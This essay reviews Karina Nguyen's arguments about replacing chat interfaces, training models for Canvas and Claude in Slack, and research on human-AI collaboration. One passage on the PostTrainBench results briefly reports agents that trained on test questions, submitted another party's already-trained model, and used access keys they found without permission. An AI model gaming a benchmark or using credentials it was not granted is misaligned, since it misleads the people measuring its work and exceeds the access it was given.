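# Karina Nguyen on AI interfaces and human-AI collaboration

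## Who Karina Nguyen is and what she argues

Karina Nguyen is a designer, engineer and AI researcher. She worked on the AI assistant Claude at Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. At OpenAI she then led the research for Canvas, an editor inside ChatGPT where a person and the model work on the same document. By 2026 she had founded a company called Thoughtful. She argues that the chat box, where a person types a request and reads a reply, limits what people can do with AI. In her view, replacing it requires both designing new screens and training the model to behave appropriately in them. She expects people to hand whole jobs to AI only after they have worked alongside it and come to trust it.

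Nguyen's complaint about chat is partly that alternatives took too long to arrive. In early 2025 she posted online that Canvas and Tasks, a ChatGPT feature for reminders and scheduled jobs, could have existed two years earlier. She wrote that the field was lagging in its form factors, her term for the ways users get access to a model's abilities. When the hosts of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, asked what had held things up, she mostly blamed a lack of attention. Around 2023, she said, few researchers thought about user experience, and only one of the product designers she knew was thinking about AI. A rival explanation is that the models were too weak, since a shared document would not have improved much on chat if the model filled it with invented facts. Her own account gives some support for this. She told the same hosts that Claude 1.3 made things up a lot, and that Anthropic's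 leadership was not convinced it should release the model.

The strongest version of Nguyen's claim about training appears in Future Interfaces' *New Interaction Paradigms & Behavioral Engineering*, a recap by the organisers of a San Francisco event where she spoke. According to the recap, there will be no real interface innovation if a model cannot correct itself accurately. Nguyen herself put it more mildly on Latent Space, where she said that every feature starts with written instructions to an existing model, and that training is needed for the cases instructions fail to fix. She also values instructions as a design tool. Lenny Distilled's *OpenAI researcher on why soft skills are the future of work* (2025) quotes her calling prompting "a new way of product development or prototyping". So the claim to test is the milder one, that instructions can achieve part of what a new interface needs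 and training has to provide the rest.

In early 2025, Nguyen posted that agents, meaning models that take actions with tools over many steps, are "a gradual progression of tasks". They begin with one-off actions, move on to collaboration, and end in delegation, where a person gives the agent a whole task and does not supervise each step. She placed Tasks and Canvas in the first two stages. When a Latent Space host read her the post five days later, she said she was not sure it was her definition of an agent, only how she thought the development made sense. The post is better read as a forecast of how people will come to rely on AI in stages, based on her view that trust grows out of working together. *Creating Agents That Co-Create*, her abstract for a conference keynote that February, describes the same shift from narrow tools to agents that collaborate.

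### The terms her argument uses

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves towards users. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which Nguyen co-authored, calls it the phase that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Post-training is easy to get wrong. In an interview that Metacast transcribed, Nguyen recalled teaching a model that it has no physical body, after which it became extremely confused. She told Latent Space that a training effort may leave a team with something like 70 versions of a model, each with its own "brain damage", and that finding the faults feels a lot like debugging software.

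Synthetic data is training material written by a model rather than a person. To make an assistant honest, for example, Nguyen's method is to break honesty down into specific situations, such as a user asking for a source the model doesn't have, and generate replies that fit the principle in each. The model then trains on those replies, in the hope that it will apply the principle to situations nobody wrote down. Nguyen traces this method to Anthropic's earlier work on training models from written principles. She calls building such datasets more art than science.

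An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of whether a model shows a wanted behaviour. Scores on one eval, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, varied so much between runs that Nguyen's team at Anthropic ran it five times and took the average. Scores also depend on how testers prompt the model. Nguyen said Claude did badly on HELM, a Stanford benchmark, because the testers had prompted it wrongly. With a new interface, nobody yet knows how people will use it, so the builder also has to guess what to test.

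Chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A model asked how many weeks there are in 200 days might first write that 200 divided by 7 is about 28.6, and only then reply. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 does this at length, and Nguyen worked on showing that text to users as the model writes it. AI Engineer's *Karina Nguyen*, a profile by the organisers of a conference where she spoke, notes that fluent reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, a problem she and her co-authors studied at Anthropic.

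Rank and colleagues give a record of an agent at work that shows well what agents do. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 ten hours on a single graphics processor to make a small model better at writing short Python functions. The small model was the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, which had no post-training. The agent first tested the small model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. Next the agent searched the web for training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, was 38% done after nearly six hours and then hit a time limit. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, tracked down a missing configuration file that was blocking the test, and did one last run on 30,000 examples. The small model then solved 37.3% of the problems. The job took 104 turns and cost $4.62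 in Claude fees, and no person stepped in.

### From newsrooms to model training

Nguyen came to AI through journalism and design. As a student at the University of California, Berkeley, she worked with its Human Rights Center and with investigative reporters, using computer vision and satellite images to check evidence. She then interned at several companies, including Dropbox, Square and the New York Times, where she built prototypes of storytelling features for phones. Anthropic, which had no openings for product engineers at the time, turned down her first application. A front-end job opened later, and in October 2022 she announced on her Substack that she was joining the company.

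She was both designer and front-end engineer there. Her first project was putting Claude in Slack, the workplace messaging app, where she found that the team couldn't build some of the features it wanted within Slack's interface. After ChatGPT appeared, her manager asked whether she could build a similar interface in two weeks. She said yes, which she now considers a beginner's mistake because she should have doubled the estimate. That interface became Claude.ai. She says she wrote roughly the first 50,000 lines of its code, with nobody reviewing them, on a team of six or seven.

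Nguyen is now one of the critics of the chat box, but she built one of the best-known examples herself, in a hurry, as a copy of a competitor's. In 2023 she was already sketching an alternative, a workspace where a person and Claude would write in the same document. She took the idea from the enchanted diary in Harry Potter that writes back to its owner. Anthropic did not make it a priority, and she moved from the product team to research.

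Her reasons for moving are less well documented. *Karina Nguyen on Model Training and AI Product*, a set of second-hand notes on one of her interviews, says she saw Claude getting good at front-end coding and wanted to stay ahead of what models could automate. She moved for the sake of her career, but the move also gave her her theory of design. She joined the group of ten or twelve people who did the post-training for the Claude 3 models, worked mainly on the smallest of them, Haiku, and wrote much of the accompanying technical document, the model card. She added a section to it on what she calls behavioural design, which means deciding how a model should act in a given setting and training it to act that way.

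She describes this as product design extended into the model itself, with the same kind of trade-offs. Anthropic wanted Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those aims conflict. A model trained to be too cautious about harm will refuse an innocent request for a short story. Changing a button or menu doesn't fix that, so someone who has spent months on such problems will naturally come to think that the interface is partly inside the model. This view also suits her skills, since few people can both design an interface and train a model.

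Nguyen left for OpenAI in May 2024. She pitched Canvas that July, which she recalls as about her first month there, and later managed a research team that worked on both training models and building features on them.

Sources differ on where Nguyen works now. AI Engineer calls her the founder of Thoughtful, which it describes as a product-research company working on trustworthy collaborative systems. The author list of *PostTrainBench*, from March 2026, confirms the affiliation by placing her at Thoughtful Lab. PrometheusRoot's *Karina Nguyen*, a profile on a site with a 2026 copyright notice, still lists her at OpenAI, as do the pages for all her best-known interviews, which were accurate when published.

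That paper is also the best evidence of what she has worked on since leaving OpenAI, but it is a slightly odd fit with her argument because it tests pure delegation. An agent gets a raw model, a target test and ten hours, and works alone. In March 2026, the best agent that Rank and colleagues tested reached an average score of 23.2%, against 51.1% for the makers' own post-trained versions of the same models. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the four raw models, where the official version scored 44.8%. The gap is closing, though perhaps not quite as fast as these numbers suggest, because the March figures average over all four models.

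None of this refutes her, since a person can measure how well delegation works and still think that most users will want to collaborate first. Some agents in the March tests also behaved in ways that would make a user hesitate. They trained on the test questions, submitted a model that someone else had already trained, or found access keys and used them without permission. But her remarks about collaboration date from early 2025, when agents could do much less on their own, and the case for working side by side has to be stronger when the agent can finish the job alone.

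### Where she has made the case

Nguyen made nearly all her public comments about interfaces in the first months of 2025, while she was at OpenAI. Besides the Latent Space interview and the keynote, she gave a lecture in CS25, a Stanford course on the type of model behind today's chatbots, and recorded a long conversation for Lenny's Podcast, a show about building products. The episode page on Lenny's Newsletter, *OpenAI researcher on why soft skills are the future of work*, lists takeaways in the host's words. People sometimes quote such lists as the guest's own words.

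| Date | Item | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to November 2025 | Essays on her Substack, *sémaphore* | Hers |
| Early 2025 | Latent Space interview | Hers, in a rough transcript |
| 9 February 2025 | Lenny's Podcast interview | Hers; the takeaways are the host's |
| 20–22 February 2025 | Keynote at the AI Engineer Summit, New York | Hers |
| Early 2025 | CS25 lecture, Stanford | Hers |
| Undated, while at OpenAI | Future Interfaces talk | The organisers' recap |
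| Undated | Talk on prompting, outlined by AI Engineer | The organisers' outline |
| March 2026 | *PostTrainBench* | Joint paper with six co-authors |

The essays cover a wider range of subjects than the talks, including Soviet subway construction and a fashion search engine she built. Two of them mark stages in her career. "As much as I shape Claude, it seems to be shaping me too" appeared on 23 May 2023 with the subtitle "Principled AGI progress, a new design mandate, and inhabiting contradiction". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The subtitle at least shows that she was linking design to model development well before Canvas. "Things I learned at Anthropic" followed on 16 May 2024, and she announced her move to OpenAI in its subtitle. Three days later Nguyen published an essay in which she asked whether reducing AI's false statements counts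 as a capability or a safety feature, and called the division between the two counterproductive.

These sources are good evidence of her reasons and of how she remembers the work, but they don't reliably show whether the designs help anyone. In early 2025 she was describing her employer's products, some only weeks or months old, to friendly hosts. One of the Latent Space hosts also ran the summit where she was about to give the keynote, and according to the Lenny's Newsletter page, its host may have invested in companies under discussion. The exact wording is also unreliable, since the Latent Space transcript often has "Cloud" in place of "Claude".

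Testing whether a shared document works better than a chat box would require giving both to comparable users and comparing what they produce. The closest evidence in the Latent Space interview is an anecdote from one of the hosts, who loved Canvas and used it to draft almost everything, but said his friends didn't really get it yet or didn't really use it.

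## How to choose an interface for a new model ability

In her CS25 lecture *RL as a Co-Design of Product and Research* (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results), Nguyen described two ways to turn AI research into a product. One is to put a new model ability into a form people already know. The other is to start with a product the builder believes in and train the model to fit it.

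Her fashion search engine came about the first way. She adapted CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to images she liked and built a search tool on it. It went viral on Twitter, she thinks because people could finally do something useful with the technology. Her early attempts to start from the product went less smoothly. At the New York Times she worked on giving readers more background to election coverage, and elsewhere on a command line that would be easier for junior engineers to use. She thinks both would have been much richer with language models.

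A builder who starts from a vision may wait years for a good enough model. According to Future Interfaces, Nguyen usually starts by prompting an existing model, which shows early on whether it is good enough. If the results are good, the feature may be days from release. If they are poor, the team has to decide whether to pay for training or ship something that works well enough.

### A whole book at once

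In 2023 Anthropic raised the amount of text Claude could read at once to 100,000 tokens, which is roughly 75,000 words, or a full-length book. Lenny's Newsletter credits Nguyen with creating the document upload that brought this ability to users. Nguyen describes the alternative as a single endless chat that Claude would never forget.

Nguyen said in her February 2025 keynote that the upload succeeded because everybody already works with documents. Familiarity can't be the whole reason, since anyone with a messaging app is used to endless chats too. The upload also suits the limits of the ability better than an endless chat does. Someone who exchanges 2,000 words a day with Claude would fill 75,000 words in about five weeks. After that the app would have to drop or compress the oldest messages, and the user couldn't easily tell which ones Claude could still use. With a file, the user knows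 what text Claude is working from, and the app can reject a file that is too long before any work starts.

Even this familiar form did not work at first. When some users attached a long document, Claude replied that it couldn't read documents. Nguyen suspected that something in the training data caused this. Her two routes therefore overlap more than the lecture suggests, because a team that borrows a familiar form may still have to train the model to recognize it.

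### Claude as a colleague in Slack

Claude in Slack started from a vision Nguyen and her colleagues had in 2022 of Claude as a "virtual teammate". Teams already talked to each other in Slack. People could tag Claude in a thread and ask what had happened in it. In one prototype Claude summarised channels from across the company every Friday.

In the keynote, Nguyen praised Slack for its affordances, the things an interface lets a person do, such as using tools, uploading images and working with several people at once. Talking to Latent Space, she stressed the drawbacks. Slack's design limited the team, which also didn't want to depend on another company's platform. She could imagine Claude reading files and connecting to Google Drive, but Anthropic never went that far and shut down Claude in Slack not long after launch. Both accounts are believable, since a team that builds inside another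 company's product can rely on habits users already have but is also bound by that company's decisions.

Anthropic has since gone back to the idea. Its undated product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, describes something very close to what Nguyen had in mind. Anyone in a channel can tag Claude, which remembers earlier conversations there and can run scheduled jobs. It also posts without being asked, for instance to bring up a thread that has gone quiet. An Anthropic support page lists file uploads, web search and connections to Google Docs, Gmail and Google Calendar.

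Slack still seems limiting for some of this. According to Anthropic's guide *tasks to try with claude tag in your workspace*, a document that Claude drafts opens at its own link. When people reply in the thread with changes, the linked draft updates. Keeping the document separate from the conversation is a sensible way around the problem Nguyen ran into.

These marketing pages contain customer praise but no usage figures. They show that Anthropic thinks the idea is worth selling again, which gives some support to Nguyen's instinct, but they can't show that teams get more done.

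### Did these tools come two years late?

The Slack story is also relevant to Nguyen's complaint that the field was slow to find new forms, because in this case the form arrived early and didn't last. In 2022 Claude could summarise a thread. Anthropic says the current version can read a bug report, write a fix, submit it as a draft and follow the automated checks until the fix is ready for review. That is much more useful to a team than taking notes, and better design could not have made the 2022 model capable of it.

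ChatGPT's Tasks feature supports Nguyen's argument better. She told Latent Space that people were already asking ChatGPT for reminders, even though they knew it couldn't set them. A researcher on a residency did the work, mostly under Nguyen's supervision, and they finished in under two months, compared with about four for Canvas. Given the demand and how quickly a small team built it, Tasks probably could have come sooner.

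But Nguyen most likes the parts of Tasks that depend on the rest of ChatGPT. A reminder can start a web search on a subject the user follows, or continue a story from the day before. In the keynote, she drew the general lesson that a feature should combine with others so that it gets more useful as models improve. She also said she noticed how familiar reminders were only after Tasks shipped. A version from early 2023 would have had much less to combine with, so it would have been closer to an alarm clock.

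The shared workspace she sketched for Claude in 2023 falls somewhere in between. It covered only writing, while Canvas also handles code. Anthropic's product team later built Artifacts, which shows Claude's documents and code in a panel beside the chat, and Projects, which keeps related files and chats together. Nguyen told Latent Space she didn't know whether that team had looked at her sketches. Anthropic could have released a rough workspace in 2023, but it couldn't have trained one the way OpenAI trained Canvas, which used output from o1-preview, a model released in September 2024.

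Nguyen came close to conceding the general point when discussing agents that operate a computer. She said people had talked about such agents since at least 2022, and that an idea often takes two or three years to become a full product. One of the hosts replied that vision models had first needed to get much better, and she agreed that perception was part of it.

### An interface that changes itself

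Nguyen's longer-term vision removes the need to choose an interface. In the keynote, Nguyen described the future interface as a blank canvas that "self morphs into your intent". It would become a programming environment for someone who wants to write code, and for a novelist it would produce tools for planning characters and seeing the structure of the plot.

Answers would also take different forms. A person who asks about the solar system would get an interactive 3D model, and someone who prefers to listen might get a podcast. On Latent Space, Nguyen called this a move from the personal computer to the "personal model", which would learn a user's tastes down to colour schemes and rounded corners.

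Some of this already worked when she described it. She had used Canvas to make a small game while on a plane, and to write code that draws a bell curve. But she had to ask for each of these, and she predicts that the model will choose the form by itself. Anthropic's current product partly does this. The Anthropic guide says Claude replies in whatever form fits the task, such as a chart, diagram or web page. Claude can build a page for new employees from a company's code and conversations, then update it as responsibilities change.

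In all of these examples, the content changes but the controls stay in the same place. The chart is new each time, but it appears in the same Slack thread, under the same kind of message, and everyone knows how to reply to it. Nguyen's blank canvas would change the controls too, which is much harder to justify because people get fast with a tool by learning where things are, and slow down when things move. Microsoft tried a modest version of changing the controls in Office 2000, with menus that hid the commands each person rarely used, and dropped it when it redesigned the main Office programs in 2007.

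The canvas would also have to pick the right layout very often. If it were right nine times out of ten, someone who starts 20 pieces of work a day would get the wrong tools twice and, because the mistakes are unpredictable, would have to check the layout all 20 times. A fixed menu could easily be less tiring, even if it suited nobody perfectly.

Nguyen's experience suggests that nine out of ten would be hard to reach. She told Latent Space that one of the trickiest problems with Canvas was deciding when a request called for Canvas and when it called for ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. She also said that working out what the user wants is one of the hardest open problems. ChatGPT only had to choose between a few known tools, and a canvas that invents its tools as it goes can go wrong in far more ways. One of the hosts found it odd that writing and coding shared the name Canvas, because he saw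 them as two different interfaces.

Adaptation makes more sense where a wrong guess does little harm. Nguyen mentioned in the lecture that Claude titles saved conversations in the user's own style, and the user loses nothing if a title is wrong.

### A model that acts unasked

Nguyen also wants the personal model to offer help before anyone asks. She gave Latent Space the example of a model that notices a user reading a certain kind of article and offers to find more every day, and she compared it to a friend.

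A model that tracks someone's habits learns what the person does, which may not be what the person wants. Someone who reads frightening news every night may be trying to stop. A friend might know that, but a model relying on the reading history would offer a daily digest of frightening news.

Nguyen was aware of the risk. When a Stanford student asked her what was missing from an AI co-worker, she said it was mainly social intelligence. Sometimes she might want coaching, and then the model should guide her through the work instead of "taking agency from me". She added that this depends on the relationship a person wants with the model and is really hard, but she didn't say how the model would find out what the person wants.

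One option is to leave the user some effort on purpose. In *How a little "productive friction" protects human agency*, Belshaw quotes Rosa Arriaga, a computing researcher at Georgia Tech, who asks, "Is it friction? Or is it reflection?" Arriaga argues that people understand a process better when they stop to think about it. Designers can therefore test a proactive model by checking whether it gives users a chance to think. If the model suggests a daily digest and waits for a yes, the user has a moment to notice the habit and decide about it, which they lose if the model simply starts sending the digest.

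The title of a post on Nguyen's newsletter, "Stay inconvenienced", sounds like the same advice, which would conflict with her wish for a model that anticipates people's needs. But the post is weak evidence that she changed her mind. The newsletter's archive dates it 28 November, apparently in 2025, and lists no author, although it lists her as the author of the older posts. The subtitle, about meeting "the most reliable presence in my life" at 3 a.m., doesn't mention AI.

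In Slack, Anthropic gives each channel a setting for how proactive Claude is, from replying only when tagged to acting alone. On bigger jobs, Claude shows its plan before it starts. These are good protections, but according to Anthropic's guide, an administrator controls the setting. Channel members who find the interruptions annoying can only tell Claude to behave differently or ask the administrator to change the level. That may be reasonable at work, where employers choose most of the software, but it would be a poor model for the personal assistant Nguyen has in mind, because only the user has a claim to decide how that assistant behaves.

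### Fewer clicks, and the case for chat

Nguyen also predicted in early 2025 that people would click on far fewer web links within a few years, because they would see the internet through a model. She told Latent Space she wanted to see a graph of website clicks over time. She gave no number, so almost any decline would fit her prediction. The graph could also be misleading, because an agent that opens 30 pages to answer one question adds 30 visits while its user clicks on nothing.

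Her forecast about clicks is in tension with her wish that people be able to check what a model tells them. Many of the examples in the Anthropic guide include links for this purpose. A chart comes with the messages its numbers came from, and an answer about a company document quotes the section and links to it. Some clicking will survive if people use those links to check answers. If they don't, Nguyen will have been right about clicks, but some of the trust she cares about will be lost.

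Nguyen usually understates the advantages of chat in her talks. She does list ChatGPT as a success of the familiar form, and says nobody knew at launch how people would use it. The limits of chat became obvious only after people used it for code and long pieces of writing. Demand for reminders also became clear through use, because people could type the request even though no such feature existed. Designers can't discover such demand from a specialised screen, because it offers only what they have already thought of.

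Much of the annoyance with chat may come from having to use it in a separate app. Tom's Guide's *I put Claude inside Slack, Figma and Asana* describes the frustration of constantly copying text between a chatbot and the apps where people work. Putting the same chat inside those apps removes the copying and doesn't require a new kind of interface. In Slack, for example, people still direct Claude by typing messages.

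Typing a request works least well when a person wants to change one part of a long text or program. Selecting a sentence takes a second, while describing it takes longer and the model may misunderstand. Asked at Stanford about AI co-workers, Nguyen said she wished for something like Tuple, a pair-programming app. She would call the model and share her screen, and it would edit her code or change the parts she highlighted. She didn't think the technology could do this yet.

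## How to train a model to be a writing partner

OpenAI released Canvas to ChatGPT's paying subscribers on 3 October 2024. It puts the shared document in a panel beside the chat. A user can select one sentence and ask for a change to that sentence alone, which is part of what Nguyen wanted from an AI co-worker. Canvas is also a good test of her claim about training, because OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) compares a specially trained version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, with ordinary GPT-4o following written instructions.

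Nguyen told Latent Space that after she pitched the project, a manager assigned five or six engineers to it, with her as the researcher. Designers, engineers and researchers worked together from the start, so they could argue about whether to fix a problem in the software or in the model.

### From instructions to a trained model

Nguyen's procedure starts with behavioural design. For Canvas, the team had to decide when ChatGPT should open a document, when it should change one passage or the whole text, when it should only comment, and how it should sound as a collaborator. Nguyen described the question of tone to Latent Space mostly as a set of open questions, such as whether a collaborator should ask more follow-up questions than a chatbot does. Follow-up questions can keep the model from writing for the wrong audience, but asking several before each paragraph would make it slower than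 writing alone. OpenAI published results for opening, editing and commenting but none for tone, so it's hard to know how well the team handled tone.

Next, the team created a prompted baseline by describing Canvas to the existing model as a tool it could use and observing how it behaved. This left some edge cases to fix in post-training.

The team then writes evaluations and makes sure the prompted baseline fails them, because a test the baseline already passes can't show whether training helps. OpenAI used more than 20 automated evaluations for Canvas. Nguyen found them hard to write because features combine in unexpected ways. For example, a user might select a paragraph and ask ChatGPT to search the web about it. The team did not test Canvas with every other ChatGPT feature.

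The team added its Canvas examples to GPT-4o's post-training data and retrained the model. It tested each new version on the Canvas evaluations and on unrelated ones, such as tests of general intelligence, because a model can get worse at other tasks as it gets better at Canvas. Nguyen thinks whoever changed the data is mainly responsible for these regressions. If only the data changed between two versions, the new data is the most likely cause.

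After that, people use the product and look for bugs. Nguyen told her Stanford audience that many of a model's oddities show up only when someone tries it by hand, and that they matter most when they are consistent.

OpenAI first shipped Canvas as a separate choice in ChatGPT's model menu, which let the team respond to complaints without waiting to merge its work into the main model. Nguyen relied heavily on what users did after release. Canvas left beta that December, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Canvas feature is a real-time editor* reports that all ChatGPT users got it then.

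### When to open the canvas

ChatGPT opened a canvas automatically when it predicted that one would help. OpenAI wanted a canvas to open for a request to write a blog post about the history of coffee beans, but not for a request for help cooking a new dinner recipe. Many requests fall between these two, and a model that opens the canvas more readily will do so more often when it helps, but will also interrupt more users who don't need it.

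In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 200 need a canvas. A strict model opens one only when the need is fairly clear, while a loose model opens one on weaker evidence.

| Invented results | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas opens when needed (of 200) | 120 | 180 |
| Canvas opens when not needed (of 800) | 16 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions (of 1,000) | 96 | 140 |
| Share of openings that were needed | 88% | 60% |

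The strict model makes fewer mistakes overall, but the loose one may still be better. It gives a canvas to 60 more people who need one and interrupts 104 more who don't, so it is better if a missing canvas is more than about 1.7 times as annoying as an unwanted one. Users who know about Canvas can ask for it, so a miss does them little harm, but new users may never discover it exists.

OpenAI leaned towards the loose setting for writing and the strict one for code, where it worried about disrupting its heaviest users. It reported 83% for writing and 94% for code and said both beat the prompted baseline, but gave no scores for that baseline. It also didn't make clear whether the percentages cover all requests or only those that needed a canvas. This matters a lot because, in the invented batch, a model that never opened a canvas would get 80% of all decisions right.

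Leon Furze, an author who advises teachers on AI, found in his early review, *Hands on with ChatGPT Canvas*, that Canvas sometimes opened automatically when he didn't need it and stayed closed when he did. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, users could typically expect a canvas for anything longer than 10 lines. That is easier to predict than a guess about intent, but it can also open a canvas for text that may not need one, such as a dinner recipe.

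### Edits, rewrites and comments

Once the document is open, the model has to choose between a targeted edit, which changes only one part, and a full rewrite. If it rewrites the page when the user wanted one sentence fixed, the user may lose phrasing they had settled on. The model can also make the opposite mistake and change only one paragraph of a story when the user wanted the whole story put in the past tense.

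OpenAI trained the model to make a targeted edit when the user had selected some text, since the selection showed exactly where to edit, and to lean towards a rewrite otherwise. The preference for rewrites was partly due to a weakness the model had in 2024. Nguyen told Latent Space that it struggled to write code changes as a list of altered lines. The team could either improve that skill or let the model rewrite the whole file, which was more accurate.

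OpenAI reported that the trained model beat the prompted baseline by 18% on targeted edits. It didn't say whether the gain was 18 percentage points or 18% of the baseline's score. If the baseline scored 50%, the trained model would score 68% in the first case and 59% in the second.

Sometimes the model should leave the document alone. A human co-author who edited the text while a writer was still discussing a possible change would quickly become annoying. ChatGPT sometimes did this, according to *Canvas again*, a forum post in which a user later asked OpenAI to bring Canvas back.

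Comments avoid this problem because the writer decides what to do with them. The writer could press a button for suggestions, click on a comment in the margin, and either make the change or have ChatGPT apply it. A wrong comment still wastes the writer's time, and comments are hard to judge automatically, so OpenAI had people judge them. The trained model's comments were 30% better in accuracy and 16% better in quality than those of GPT-4o with detailed instructions.

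These are the most impressive published results, but they come from the company selling the product. OpenAI didn't say how many people judged the comments, who they were or how many comments they saw, and it didn't test whether people who received the comments ended up with better documents. When discussing the decision to open a canvas, it acknowledged that a prompted baseline depends heavily on the exact prompt, so better instructions might have closed some of the gap. The results support Nguyen's milder claim that training could improve on instructions, but only for one model in 2024.

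### Learning from another model's writing

Nguyen said in the CS25 lecture that her team post-trained Canvas purely on synthetic data, including output from o1-preview. Training on that output is a form of distillation, in which a stronger model produces examples of the desired behaviour and a cheaper or faster model learns from them. For Canvas, the examples could show a useful comment on a weak paragraph, or an edit that leaves the rest of the page untouched.

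The main attraction is speed, since the team can decide on a new behaviour and produce examples without hiring people to write them. Nguyen said a team often doesn't need many examples, so researchers can read them themselves, or have another model check them if they trust it. She cares more about variety than quantity. For a document that several people edit, she would simulate users with different preferences and train the model on those simulations.

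Training on a model's output can also make writing more uniform. One student compared this to Airbnb listings that all look the same, and asked how to avoid it. Nguyen suggested preserving the variety that a language model has before post-training, when it can still imitate almost anyone. She would also have AI generate pairs of answers and mark the better one, which lets the team choose what to reward. For example, the team can teach the model to avoid emojis and heavy formatting, which average human raters may prefer.

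To improve the model's writing, Nguyen worked with writers and model designers at OpenAI. They first asked what makes a good email, for instance, and turned the answers into a rubric. People inside the company then used the rubric to grade and compare new and old models. The work focused mostly on nonfiction that people already wrote with ChatGPT, such as emails, blog posts and cover letters.

Furze thought Canvas was designed with little understanding of writers. Its toolbar had buttons to change a text's length or reading level, polish it and add emojis, and he called these options terrible. He wanted buttons to check the logic, suggest counterarguments or examine a story's structure. He much preferred the coding buttons, and guessed they were better because programmers had built Canvas.

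Nguyen's account shows that writers were involved, at least in judging the model's prose. But Furze's point about the toolbar still seems right. It's much easier to check whether a text got shorter than whether a counterargument is strong, so a team that develops features by measuring them may end up favouring shallow ones. Users could type any of Furze's requests into the chat, but as he says, a toolbar is useful because it shows people what the model can do.

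### Why fiction is harder to train

Nguyen gives two reasons why novels are much harder for a model to write than emails. In her keynote, she said that a model predicting the next word picks up an author's style easily but can make a mistake that ruins the plot. Suppose a story depends on 100 details, and the model has a 99% chance of keeping each one consistent. If the errors are independent, only about 37% of stories will have no contradictions. Nguyen thinks reinforcement learning might help models recover from such mistakes. She also told the Stanford students that a model may need what human writers have, including somewhere to draft and edit and several days to do it.

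Her other reason is that good fiction is hard to measure. A model trying to solve an equation gets a clear signal about whether it succeeded, but readers disagree about which novels are good. Nguyen suggested judging more objective parts separately, such as whether a science fiction world follows its own rules and whether the characters develop. These checks would catch some bad novels, but a story can pass them all and still be dull.

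Canvas may show how a model can lose a quality that is hard to measure. Nguyen told Latent Space that the first Canvas model was "much more creative" than the GPT-4o with Canvas she was using in early 2025. She attributed the change to the complexity of the training data and of successive versions, which can behave differently even when the team uses the same material. Her remark is only one person's impression, but a loss of creativity is far easier to miss than a large drop in maths ability, which the regression tests would have detected.

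### Does AI creativity need a human partner?

In the keynote, Nguyen said that creativity "is enabled only through human-AI collaboration". She was describing a future kind of agent that would help people invent things, and she hoped new interfaces would let both people and AI contribute. Taken literally, her claim means AI can't be creative alone. But in her Stanford lecture, she imagined a model that follows the news for a week, reflects on it and then writes something unprompted.

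A 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, also counts against the literal version. Trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who didn't know which was which, strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from instructions, but preferred the AI passages after the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works. Nobody wrote alongside the model, although it learned from books that people had written. The result fits Nguyen's view of training well, but passages this short can't show whether a model can hold a plot together.

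Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested a more modest version of the claim, that people and AI do better together than either does alone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The paper pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of work, not only writing. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions, but few of the tasks were creative, and the gain on those was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pairs tended to beat both partners working alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

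That pattern is awkward for Nguyen, because models have improved a lot since those experiments, all of which came out before Canvas. If a model now writes a better cover letter than its user, the user's changes may well make the letter worse. Collaboration should work better where the person knows something the model doesn't, such as what happened in their own life or what they want the story to mean.

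Collaboration can also help each writer while making writing as a whole less varied. In Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to each other.

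For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested a setup closer to a shared document. Their 118 participants, from India and the United States, wrote with or without AI suggestions that appeared as they typed. The suggestions pushed the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. So a text may not sound like the person writing it, even when that person stays involved throughout.

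People may also feel less like authors. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays, and most of them couldn't correctly quote a sentence from what they had just written. The groups were small, and people who let ChatGPT write most of an essay are not using it the way Nguyen intends. Canvas might do better if it led people to write more themselves, but a button that rewrites the whole document makes it easy to leave the writing to the model.

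One of the Latent Space hosts gave a more encouraging example. He wrote ten jokes for a blog post and asked ChatGPT for ten more, but thought they were all horrible. He then told it to criticise its own jokes and try again, and found that going back and forth over the draft worked much better. He supplied the taste, which is probably the best reason to have a human partner, at least until models have better taste than their users.

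### What became of Canvas

OpenAI removed the original model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 28 May, it announced that Canvas, the original interface, would no longer work with its newer model, GPT-5.5, and that paying users could keep using Canvas with older models for a limited time.

Its replacement, the writing block, puts an editable draft inside the chat. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can still select a sentence and ask for a change to it, or open a larger editor. The model no longer has to decide when to open a second panel, only when to use a block, and a wrong choice matters less because the draft appears in the conversation either way.

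The change made things worse for people with long projects. *Canvas again* describes developing stories and screenplays by arguing over ideas in the chat and keeping the accepted version in the canvas. With writing blocks, drafts scroll out of view as the conversation continues, and each full revision adds another competing copy. *Canvas again* also asks for documents that don't vanish when OpenAI retires a model. The request points to a practical drawback of Nguyen's approach, since an interface that depends on a specially trained model needs attention every time the model changes.

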